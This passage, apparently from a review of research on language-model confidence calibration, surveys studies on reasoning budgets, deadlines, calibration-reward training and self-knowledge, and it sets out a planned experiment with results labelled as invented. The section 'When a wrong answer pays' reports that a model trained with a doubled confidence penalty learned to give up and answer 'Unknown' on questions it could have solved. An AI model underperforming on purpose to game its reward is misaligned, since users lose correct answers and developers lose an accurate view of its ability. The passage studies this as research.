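A smaller reasoning budget might reduce overconfidence if long reasoning makes a model surer of its mistakes. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a result of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers removed the confidence labels from 300 statements in reports by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, and asked Gemini to restore them. The panel's scientists assign these labels, which range from low to very high, to show how confident they are in each statement.

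Gemini's labels were on average 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a list of possible causes of cancer, the error grew from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

Gemini was predicting how sure the scientists were, and nobody asked how sure it was of its own predictions, so these percentages are not overconfidence gaps as defined earlier. Gemini could label a statement "high confidence" while having little confidence in that label. The experiment shows a related fault, which is that some reasoning led Gemini to overrate the evidence for scientific claims.

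More reasoning didn't steadily raise or lower accuracy either. Gemini restored 41.7% of the climate labels with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. A time limit could therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on where it cuts the reasoning off.

A deadline may also leave no time to look things up. When Gemini could search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose to 88.3%, and its labels were much less inflated. But the IPCC publishes its statements with the labels attached, so Gemini may simply have found the answers.

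Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured the confidence of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their own answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions that a model got wrong at all three levels, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high effort, but by only 2 points for Claude. Because every answer to these questions was wrong, the ECE equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in wrong answers when they reasoned for longer.

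A perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose extra reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, and the model raises its confidence on every question from 50% to 60%. It stays calibrated, but its confidence in its remaining mistakes rises by 10 percentage points. Looking only at questions the model still gets wrong after reasoning leaves out those where the added confidence was justified.

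Across all questions, the effect of reasoning effort depended on the subject. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered their ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. This makes sense because a model can often work out a science problem, whereas SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that reasoning can't supply. Less reasoning should then increase overconfidence on problems a model can work out and reduce it somewhat on facts it can only recall.

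A tight schedule can also leave no time to review an answer. Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and rate its confidence in the answer again. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. But it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers rated between 90% and 95%. Skipping the review would therefore have made calibration worse for the first two models and better for Claude.

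Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that extra reasoning can cause overconfidence, but in their tests Llama 3.1 8B was most overconfident when it reasoned least. They wrote 47 questions with built-in traps and used four prompts, from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches and check the work. Accuracy was 46.1% for direct answers and 73.9% with the most reasoning, while the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) fell from 0.493 to 0.245. These figures imply that average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

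Their argument rests on the ECE, which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 from the least reasoning to the most. These values can't be right if the overconfidence gaps are. Errors that cancel out in the gap still count towards the ECE, so the ECE can't be smaller than the gap. Yet where the gap is 0.245, they report an ECE of 0.015.

The gaps are also uncertain. The researchers could use only 42% of the responses. The rest were often unusable because the model gave no readable confidence figure, and a model may be more likely to omit the figure when it is unsure. The researchers also prompted for shorter or longer reasoning without enforcing a limit.

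### A real clock

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) enforced a deadline on Claude Haiku 5.5. The model saw measurements of a simulated laboratory sample and had to accept or reject it. Apart from a tiny handling charge, accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting earned nothing, so the model should accept any sample that is more likely good than bad. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample automatically. A late "accept" therefore earned nothing even when the sample was good, while a late "reject" had the same result as one given on time.

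One sample had a 99.98% chance of being good. Haiku rejected it in fast mode, where it answers directly. In thinking mode, where it can reason first, Haiku accepted the sample but missed a 2.1-second deadline, so the system threw the sample away.

More generally, Haiku took longest on the cases where its answer was most valuable. The researchers recorded the thinking mode's answers to 1,200 decisions and calculated the effect of a 2.1-second deadline. Answers that would have been late were worth about 0.25 points more than rejecting, on average, compared with 0.05 for those that would have been on time. Answers that used more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 points more than rejecting, and all of them would have missed the deadline.

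Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrive on time hides this loss. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which answers are worth 0.2 on average and half arrive on time, so the estimated benefit is 0.1 per decision. If the on-time answers are worth 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35, the real benefit is only 0.025. For Haiku's answers, this method gave about twice the true value.

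The experiment scored decisions rather than confidence, but the same selection could distort a measurement of calibration. If researchers calculate the overconfidence gap only from answers that arrive on time, they leave out the cases that needed the most thought. The measured gap could then change with the deadline even if the model's confidence in every case stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by recording late answers too. The laboratory task would suit such a test because the exact probability that each sample is good is known.

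A model may respond more slowly for reasons that don't appear in its prompt. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but the share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

The effects of a deadline also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions in its fast mode, and the researchers did not detect that thinking improved them or that the deadline changed how much thinking helped.

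Even when the prompt mentions a deadline, a model may not act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining.

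The models were able to negotiate faster. An average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, so even the shortest time limit was long enough for six messages. When the researchers limited the number of messages instead, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, even when the limit was five.

An urgent reminder with each message raised the deal rate even more than the countdown did, although it did not say how much time was left. Repeating the original limit raised the rate only from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for the countdown in the same batch of tests. When the models were told to estimate the remaining time themselves, GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5-mini's fell slightly, from 16.3% to 14.3%. The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten models and settings.

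Sehgal and colleagues measured behaviour rather than confidence. The models had read a time limit stated once at the start but made little use of it, although they could act on time when a cue appeared next to the decision. A warning that a model's confidence is unreliable, such as a record of past errors at the top of a long conversation, might lose its effect in the same way.

### Pressure that builds up during a task

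Wang, Bai and colleagues also tested models under a countdown that ran down as they reasoned. In their game BombRush, a model moves across a grid to find a hidden bomb before it explodes, and writing 500 tokens might use up 5 seconds. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ 32B wrote less at each step as time ran out, but wrote a steady amount without a time limit. Qwen2.5 72B was brief throughout. The distilled DeepSeek model cut its reasoning after the first step with or without the limit, so the countdown can't explain all of that change.

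The game did not include questions about the models' confidence, but it showed that a countdown can make some models reason less, even without an outside limit on tokens. The effect on calibration would depend on whether the remaining steps needed much reasoning.

In longer tasks, the model may stop too early. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Polished but Unresolved*, studied Qwen3-14B as it planned trips that had to meet several strict requirements. It often submitted plans that looked finished but broke some of the requirements. A probe trained on the model's activations at the start of each action separated these premature submissions from both good submissions and useful further work, with an AUROC of 0.916.

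The researchers call the underlying state "late-stage pressure", meaning an internal pull towards submitting that need not come from a time limit. Without steering, the model continued working 28% of the time at points where it risked submitting too early. Steering its activations away from the pressure state raised this to 35–41%, depending on how the researchers calculated the direction. Steering towards the state left it at 25–28%. Steering could therefore delay submission, but there is little sign that it could make the model submit sooner.

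Adding information to the context had a much larger effect. Qwen continued working 70% of the time when the researchers listed the requirements the plan still failed to meet, 78% when they instead matched each unmet requirement to a likely next step, and 87% when they did both.

This doesn't show whether Qwen was overconfident. It may have been confident that the plan was complete, or it may have submitted the plan despite low confidence. Asking for its confidence before each submission would help distinguish the two. Barkan and colleagues asked for confidence during coding tasks and found that the Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked, but the tasks did not vary in time pressure.

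### Does pressure bring the old confidence back?

None of these experiments put a model under time pressure after showing it that its confidence was unreliable. It therefore appears to be untested whether pressure makes a model fall back on confidence it had learned to distrust.

*REHEARSE*, the experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave models a scored record of their past confidence, comes close to testing this. If a model needs to reason to use its record, the record should have helped more when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. On average, the record reduced the ECE about as much without that instruction. This is some evidence that a small reasoning budget does not necessarily stop a model from using its record. But the experiment only left out an instruction to reason and did not impose a limit, and two of the four models, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, reason before answering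 anyway.

A direct test would need four groups of conversations. Half of the conversations would show the model outcomes that contradict its confidence, and the other half would contain neutral material of the same length. Half of each kind would then add time pressure. In all four groups, the model would rate its chance of success on the same new tasks and decide whether to attempt them. The results below are invented.

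| | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 90% confidence, 60% success | 70% confidence, 60% success |
| Time pressure | 90% confidence, 50% success | 80% confidence, 50% success |

Without time pressure, the evidence reduces the overconfidence gap from 30 points to 10. With time pressure, it reduces the gap from 40 points to 30. The interaction is the difference between these two changes:

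(30 − 40) − (10 − 30) = +10 points

The model corrects 10 points less in response to the evidence when it is under pressure. If we use the groups without evidence as the "before" measurement, the persistence share rises from 0.33 to 0.75.

The two measures can give different results. If the evidence had reduced the gap under pressure from 40 points to 20, it would have removed 20 points in both conditions, and the interaction would have been zero. The persistence share would still have risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Researchers should decide which measure matters before running the experiment.

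In this example, time pressure also lowers the success rate, so a model that has learned from unhurried work that it succeeds 60% of the time could apply that lesson perfectly and still be 10 points overconfident when it has to hurry. Barkan and colleagues kept the success rate at 50% by choosing tasks whose outcomes they already knew. The new experiment could use tasks that have the same outcome, success or failure, with and without the time limit. Pressure could then affect only the model's confidence and decisions. However, extra time makes the least difference on such tasks.

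The decisions need their own analysis, because pressure might leave stated confidence unchanged but make the model rely on it more. Let C be the model's confidence in a task before it has seen any evidence or pressure. E is 1 if the model has seen the evidence and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 under pressure and 0 otherwise. The chance of attempting a task is then

Pr(attempt) = σ(a + bE + cP + dEP + C × (β₀ + β_E E + β_P P + β_EP EP))

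The expression multiplying C is the decision weight of confidence. If the evidence lowers this weight, β_E is negative. If pressure restores some of the lost weight, beyond any effect it has without the evidence, β_EP is positive. For this part of the test, the evidence should show that the model's confidence doesn't distinguish tasks it can do from tasks it can't, since only then should the weight fall.

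Each kind of time pressure would need its own version of the experiment:

- For urgent wording, researchers should use several phrasings and a neutral sentence of similar length, and none of them should forbid the model to abstain.
- For a smaller reasoning budget, the system should enforce the limit and leave the prompt unchanged.
- For a real clock, the researchers should save late answers and score them separately from the action the system took.
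- For pressure that builds up, they should present the evidence early and measure confidence at several later points. Repeating the evidence in some conversations would show whether it had merely faded.

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting the effect of the evidence alone. If N conversations are split equally between the groups and the model's confidence varies between them with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the interaction in confidence is

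4s / √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of the evidence, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many conversations. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,600 conversations give a standard error of 2 points, which is enough to detect an interaction of 10 points but not one of 3. The contract experiment used 512 orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Running each order once in each of the four groups would give 2,048 conversations per model and a standard error of about 1.8 points.

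## Can training repair the signal, and does the repair carry over?

Models usually keep much of their overconfidence when the prompt includes a record of past failures. Training can remove most of it, as the opening Llama-3-8B example showed, but whether the correction carries over to other kinds of question depends on what the model learned.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and claiming certainty never lowers the reward.

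A developer can instead make the model state its confidence and subtract a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. The expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

If the model states 95%, the penalty is almost nothing when the answer is right but 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is wrong:

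0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625

Overstating its confidence costs the model an extra 0.1225, which is (0.95 − 0.60)². For any true chance p and stated confidence c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model can't change the first term by stating a different confidence, and the second is zero only when c = p.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted this penalty from the usual reward for a right answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model that states its true chance p of being right receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This average rises with p, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

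Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, two thirds of which had one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence. Another copy was trained with the correctness reward alone. In the table, "other sets" is the average of six question sets that the models did not train on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

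| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The copy with the correctness reward had an ECE equal to its error rate, on HotpotQA and elsewhere, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed 94% of the original model's calibration error there, but only about half on the other sets. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to the same question on unfamiliar sets, its confidence in them still tended to add up to more than 100%.

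The gains came mostly from the changed weights rather than the written analysis. Asking the copy trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Some ways of improving calibration reduce accuracy more than others. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RLCR. This gave the best calibration on subjects other than mathematics, with an ECE of 0.18 compared with 0.25 for RLCR alone. But accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage made the model forget other skills.

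### When a wrong answer pays

Giving the confidence penalty more weight can reward a model for failing on purpose. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that states its true chance p earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model could instead earn zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The model would earn more by giving up when its chance of success is below the value in the second column.

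| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Models that stopped attempting questions sometimes responded "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This replaced many answers the model could have got right, though a developer might welcome it as abstention.

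The incentive to give up did not always have an effect. With the double penalty, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of math problems but hardly changed on another, even though the model solved only a third of the hard problems in the second set.

The single Brier penalty, which RLCR uses, lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points across the four question sets. But removing the incentive to fail doesn't guarantee that training will preserve accuracy. A mixture of the Brier and logarithmic rules, which also lacks that incentive, reduced accuracy on easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

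### Learning from how a task turns out

RLCR scores the model's confidence in an answer it has just given. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, needs to predict whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent wrote an action and then its confidence that the attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, a reward based on the Brier score compared each stated confidence with the outcome.

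Before training, the agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts because failed attempts ran longer. Its average confidence across all steps was 47.5% before training and 8% to 16% afterwards, depending on which of four versions of the reward it received. If 5.7% is the true rate, between 6% and 25% of the excess confidence remained after training (a persistence share of 0.06 to 0.25).

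The models in the contract experiment corrected their confidence much less than Hathidara's agent did, but they saw at most nine outcomes, while the agent trained on 2,880 attempts (120 rounds of 24). The comparison therefore doesn't show that training makes better use of each outcome.

Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare, and an agent could match that part by stating 6% confidence at every step. But training also made high confidence a better sign of success. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

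The trained agent learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. Before training, in a separate check where it always chose the most probable output, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first-step confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. Hathidara had also chosen in advance to test whether early confidence differed between successful and failed attempts at the same task, and training did not detectably improve this. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training did improve it at first, but the gain disappeared over the full length of the attempts.

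Repairing stated confidence may also make another signal worse. In a version that learned from recorded attempts, the agent's token probabilities became much more concentrated, especially on steps from failed attempts. This concentration predicted success with an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in a simulated online shop, both worse than chance, while stated confidence reached 0.72 and 0.85. This version also rewarded the agent for copying recorded actions, which alone could have concentrated the probabilities. Even so, a developer who trains one confidence signal and uses another to make decisions could make those decisions worse.

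### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency elsewhere

Better confidence on unfamiliar questions could come from a general ability to detect mistakes or from a cue that often accompanies correct answers. Yax and colleagues separated these possibilities in ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and phi-4. The models answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, academic subjects and arithmetic without reasoning first, so the researchers could read the probability each model gave to every option.

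They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They also calculated how consistent its answers would be if it answered the same question many times:

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads them across the options. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. In the invented examples below, option A is correct.

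| Probability of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

A model can calculate its consistency without knowing which option is correct. Consistency is the same in the first and last rows, but the model is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other.

The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering. They tested on whole topics left out of the training questions. The trained prediction had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the models stated before training. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

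For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence followed different things in medicine and arithmetic:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is close to the training problems, which included multiplication by longer numbers and addition of one-digit numbers. The medical test covered eye diseases, skin diseases and physiology, which were absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic answered medical or academic questions, their confidence also switched to following consistency. The further a test question was from the training material, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy.

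Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. With more training on medicine, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of knowledge. In their view, a model can detect how consistent its answers are on any question, but it learns which consistent answers are wrong only from being shown the results, and what it learns applies only to similar questions.

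When a model is good at a subject, consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy because most of its consistent answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects with 90% confidence, and gives nearly the same answer whenever a question is repeated. It gets 90 right in chemistry but only 30 in local history, where its training text repeated the same errors many times. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in chemistry and 60 percentage points too high in history. Asking each history question a hundred times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would keep giving the same wrong answers.

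Qwen3.5-9B made this kind of mistake on the medical test. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. To predict 1%, it would need evidence that its preferred option was wrong, and that evidence should usually have led it to prefer another option. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors without outside information.

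That probably isn't true of all of them, since Yang and Jia found that models sometimes contradict their own wrong answers when asked about the facts separately. Trained confidence also still correlates strongly with accuracy (0.81), and on the medical and academic tests its correlation with consistency was only about 0.12 higher on average. It is therefore useful in new subjects, but it fails on mistakes the model makes consistently, where users most need a warning.

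The same substitution could explain why RLCR removed only about half of the calibration error on unfamiliar question sets. This is a conjecture, because RLCR used free-form answers with reasoning, while Yax and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model's confidence could also be useful without containing anything specific to that model, since every model can lower its confidence when a question looks hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for self-knowledge beyond this shared sense of difficulty. Without training the models, they asked each one whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and separately had it try.

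They then compared the models in pairs. If Claude's stated confidence on a question is higher than Gemini's, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to answer it correctly. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance, the average was 0.037 for factual questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. This small effect disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. They conclude that Claude's self-assessment describes Gemini's performance about as well as it describes Claude's.

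An easier set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved the problem before predicting whether they could. The effect came mainly from pairs with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, and it was not significant between two reasoning models. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, because the model has to do the task to predict whether it can. For a user, though, a quick attempt may still give a reliable estimate.

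In another test, they asked one or two representative models per question set 20 times about their ability and used the share of "yes" replies to predict success. The average opinion of all the models predicted success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63 using its own replies and 0.74 using the group's. This is weaker evidence than the pairwise comparison, because averaging over many models can cancel their individual errors even if each has some knowledge of itself.

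There is also evidence against the strong conclusion that models have no information about their own abilities:

- A yes-or-no reply hides differences in degree. Two models that would state 95% and 60% both say "yes", so the comparison in pairs can't detect that one is surer.
- In Wang, Hofweber and colleagues' test, confidence based on repeated answers helped to tell which of two training checkpoints had answered the same question correctly. The model's behavior therefore contained information specific to each checkpoint, even if its stated confidence might not have.
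- On most question sets, XCONF worked slightly better with a model's own record than with another model's, so the part specific to the model was small but not zero.
- Moran and Whiting themselves cite Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did.

Binder and colleagues' result fits well with Yax and colleagues' results. A model may be able to predict which answer it will give, and how firmly, without being able to predict whether the answer is right.

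This limits what a model can learn from feedback about its record. Suppose two models each predict they can answer the same 80 of 100 questions, and each gets 48 of those 80 right. One fails mostly at chemistry and the other mostly at history. If a developer tells both that they succeeded 60% of the time, both can remove the overconfidence gap by lowering their confidence to 60%, but neither learns which subject to avoid. Similarly, in the contract experiment, the Claude Sonnet models became much more cautious but only slightly better at choosing contracts.

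A record broken down by subject would give each model more information. But if feedback in the prompt works like training, it will help mainly on questions similar to those in the record, so the record would need to include outcomes from every kind of task the model will face.

### Does the trained confidence drive what the model does?

None of these experiments shows that trained confidence keeps affecting a model's decisions in subjects where that confidence has stopped tracking accuracy. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after answering, so the number can't change the answer it describes. Hathidara's agent also chose each action before stating its confidence, and in ALFWorld its success rate hardly changed. The copies that Yax and colleagues trained could no longer answer questions, so the researchers could not test whether the new confidence affected the answers.

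An outside program can still use a model's confidence to choose the output. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and had a program choose among them by vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. Across seven question sets, six of them outside the training material, this was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, so on average the trained confidence still helped in new subjects. The weighting can't help when every sampled answer contains the same mistake.

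Tan and colleagues provide the closest evidence about the model's own decisions. With the double penalty, Qwen2.5-3B gave up more often on harder questions, so training had linked its willingness to answer to its chance of success. But the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. The experiment also doesn't show that the model used its confidence to decide, because it could have learned to recognize hard questions directly.

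Models without calibration training give us reason to expect that confidence will continue to influence whether a trained model answers. Gemma 3 27B's abstentions followed its stated confidence even though that confidence was a poor guide to correctness. None of the training methods described here trains a model to rely less on its confidence when a subject is unfamiliar. If a trained model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, it will probably apply the same threshold to an entrenched mistake about history as to a well-founded answer about chemistry.

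A developer could check this by training a model with RLCR on one subject and then letting it abstain on questions increasingly far from that subject. If the decision weight stayed high while AUROC fell, the model would be relying on its confidence beyond the range where training repaired it.
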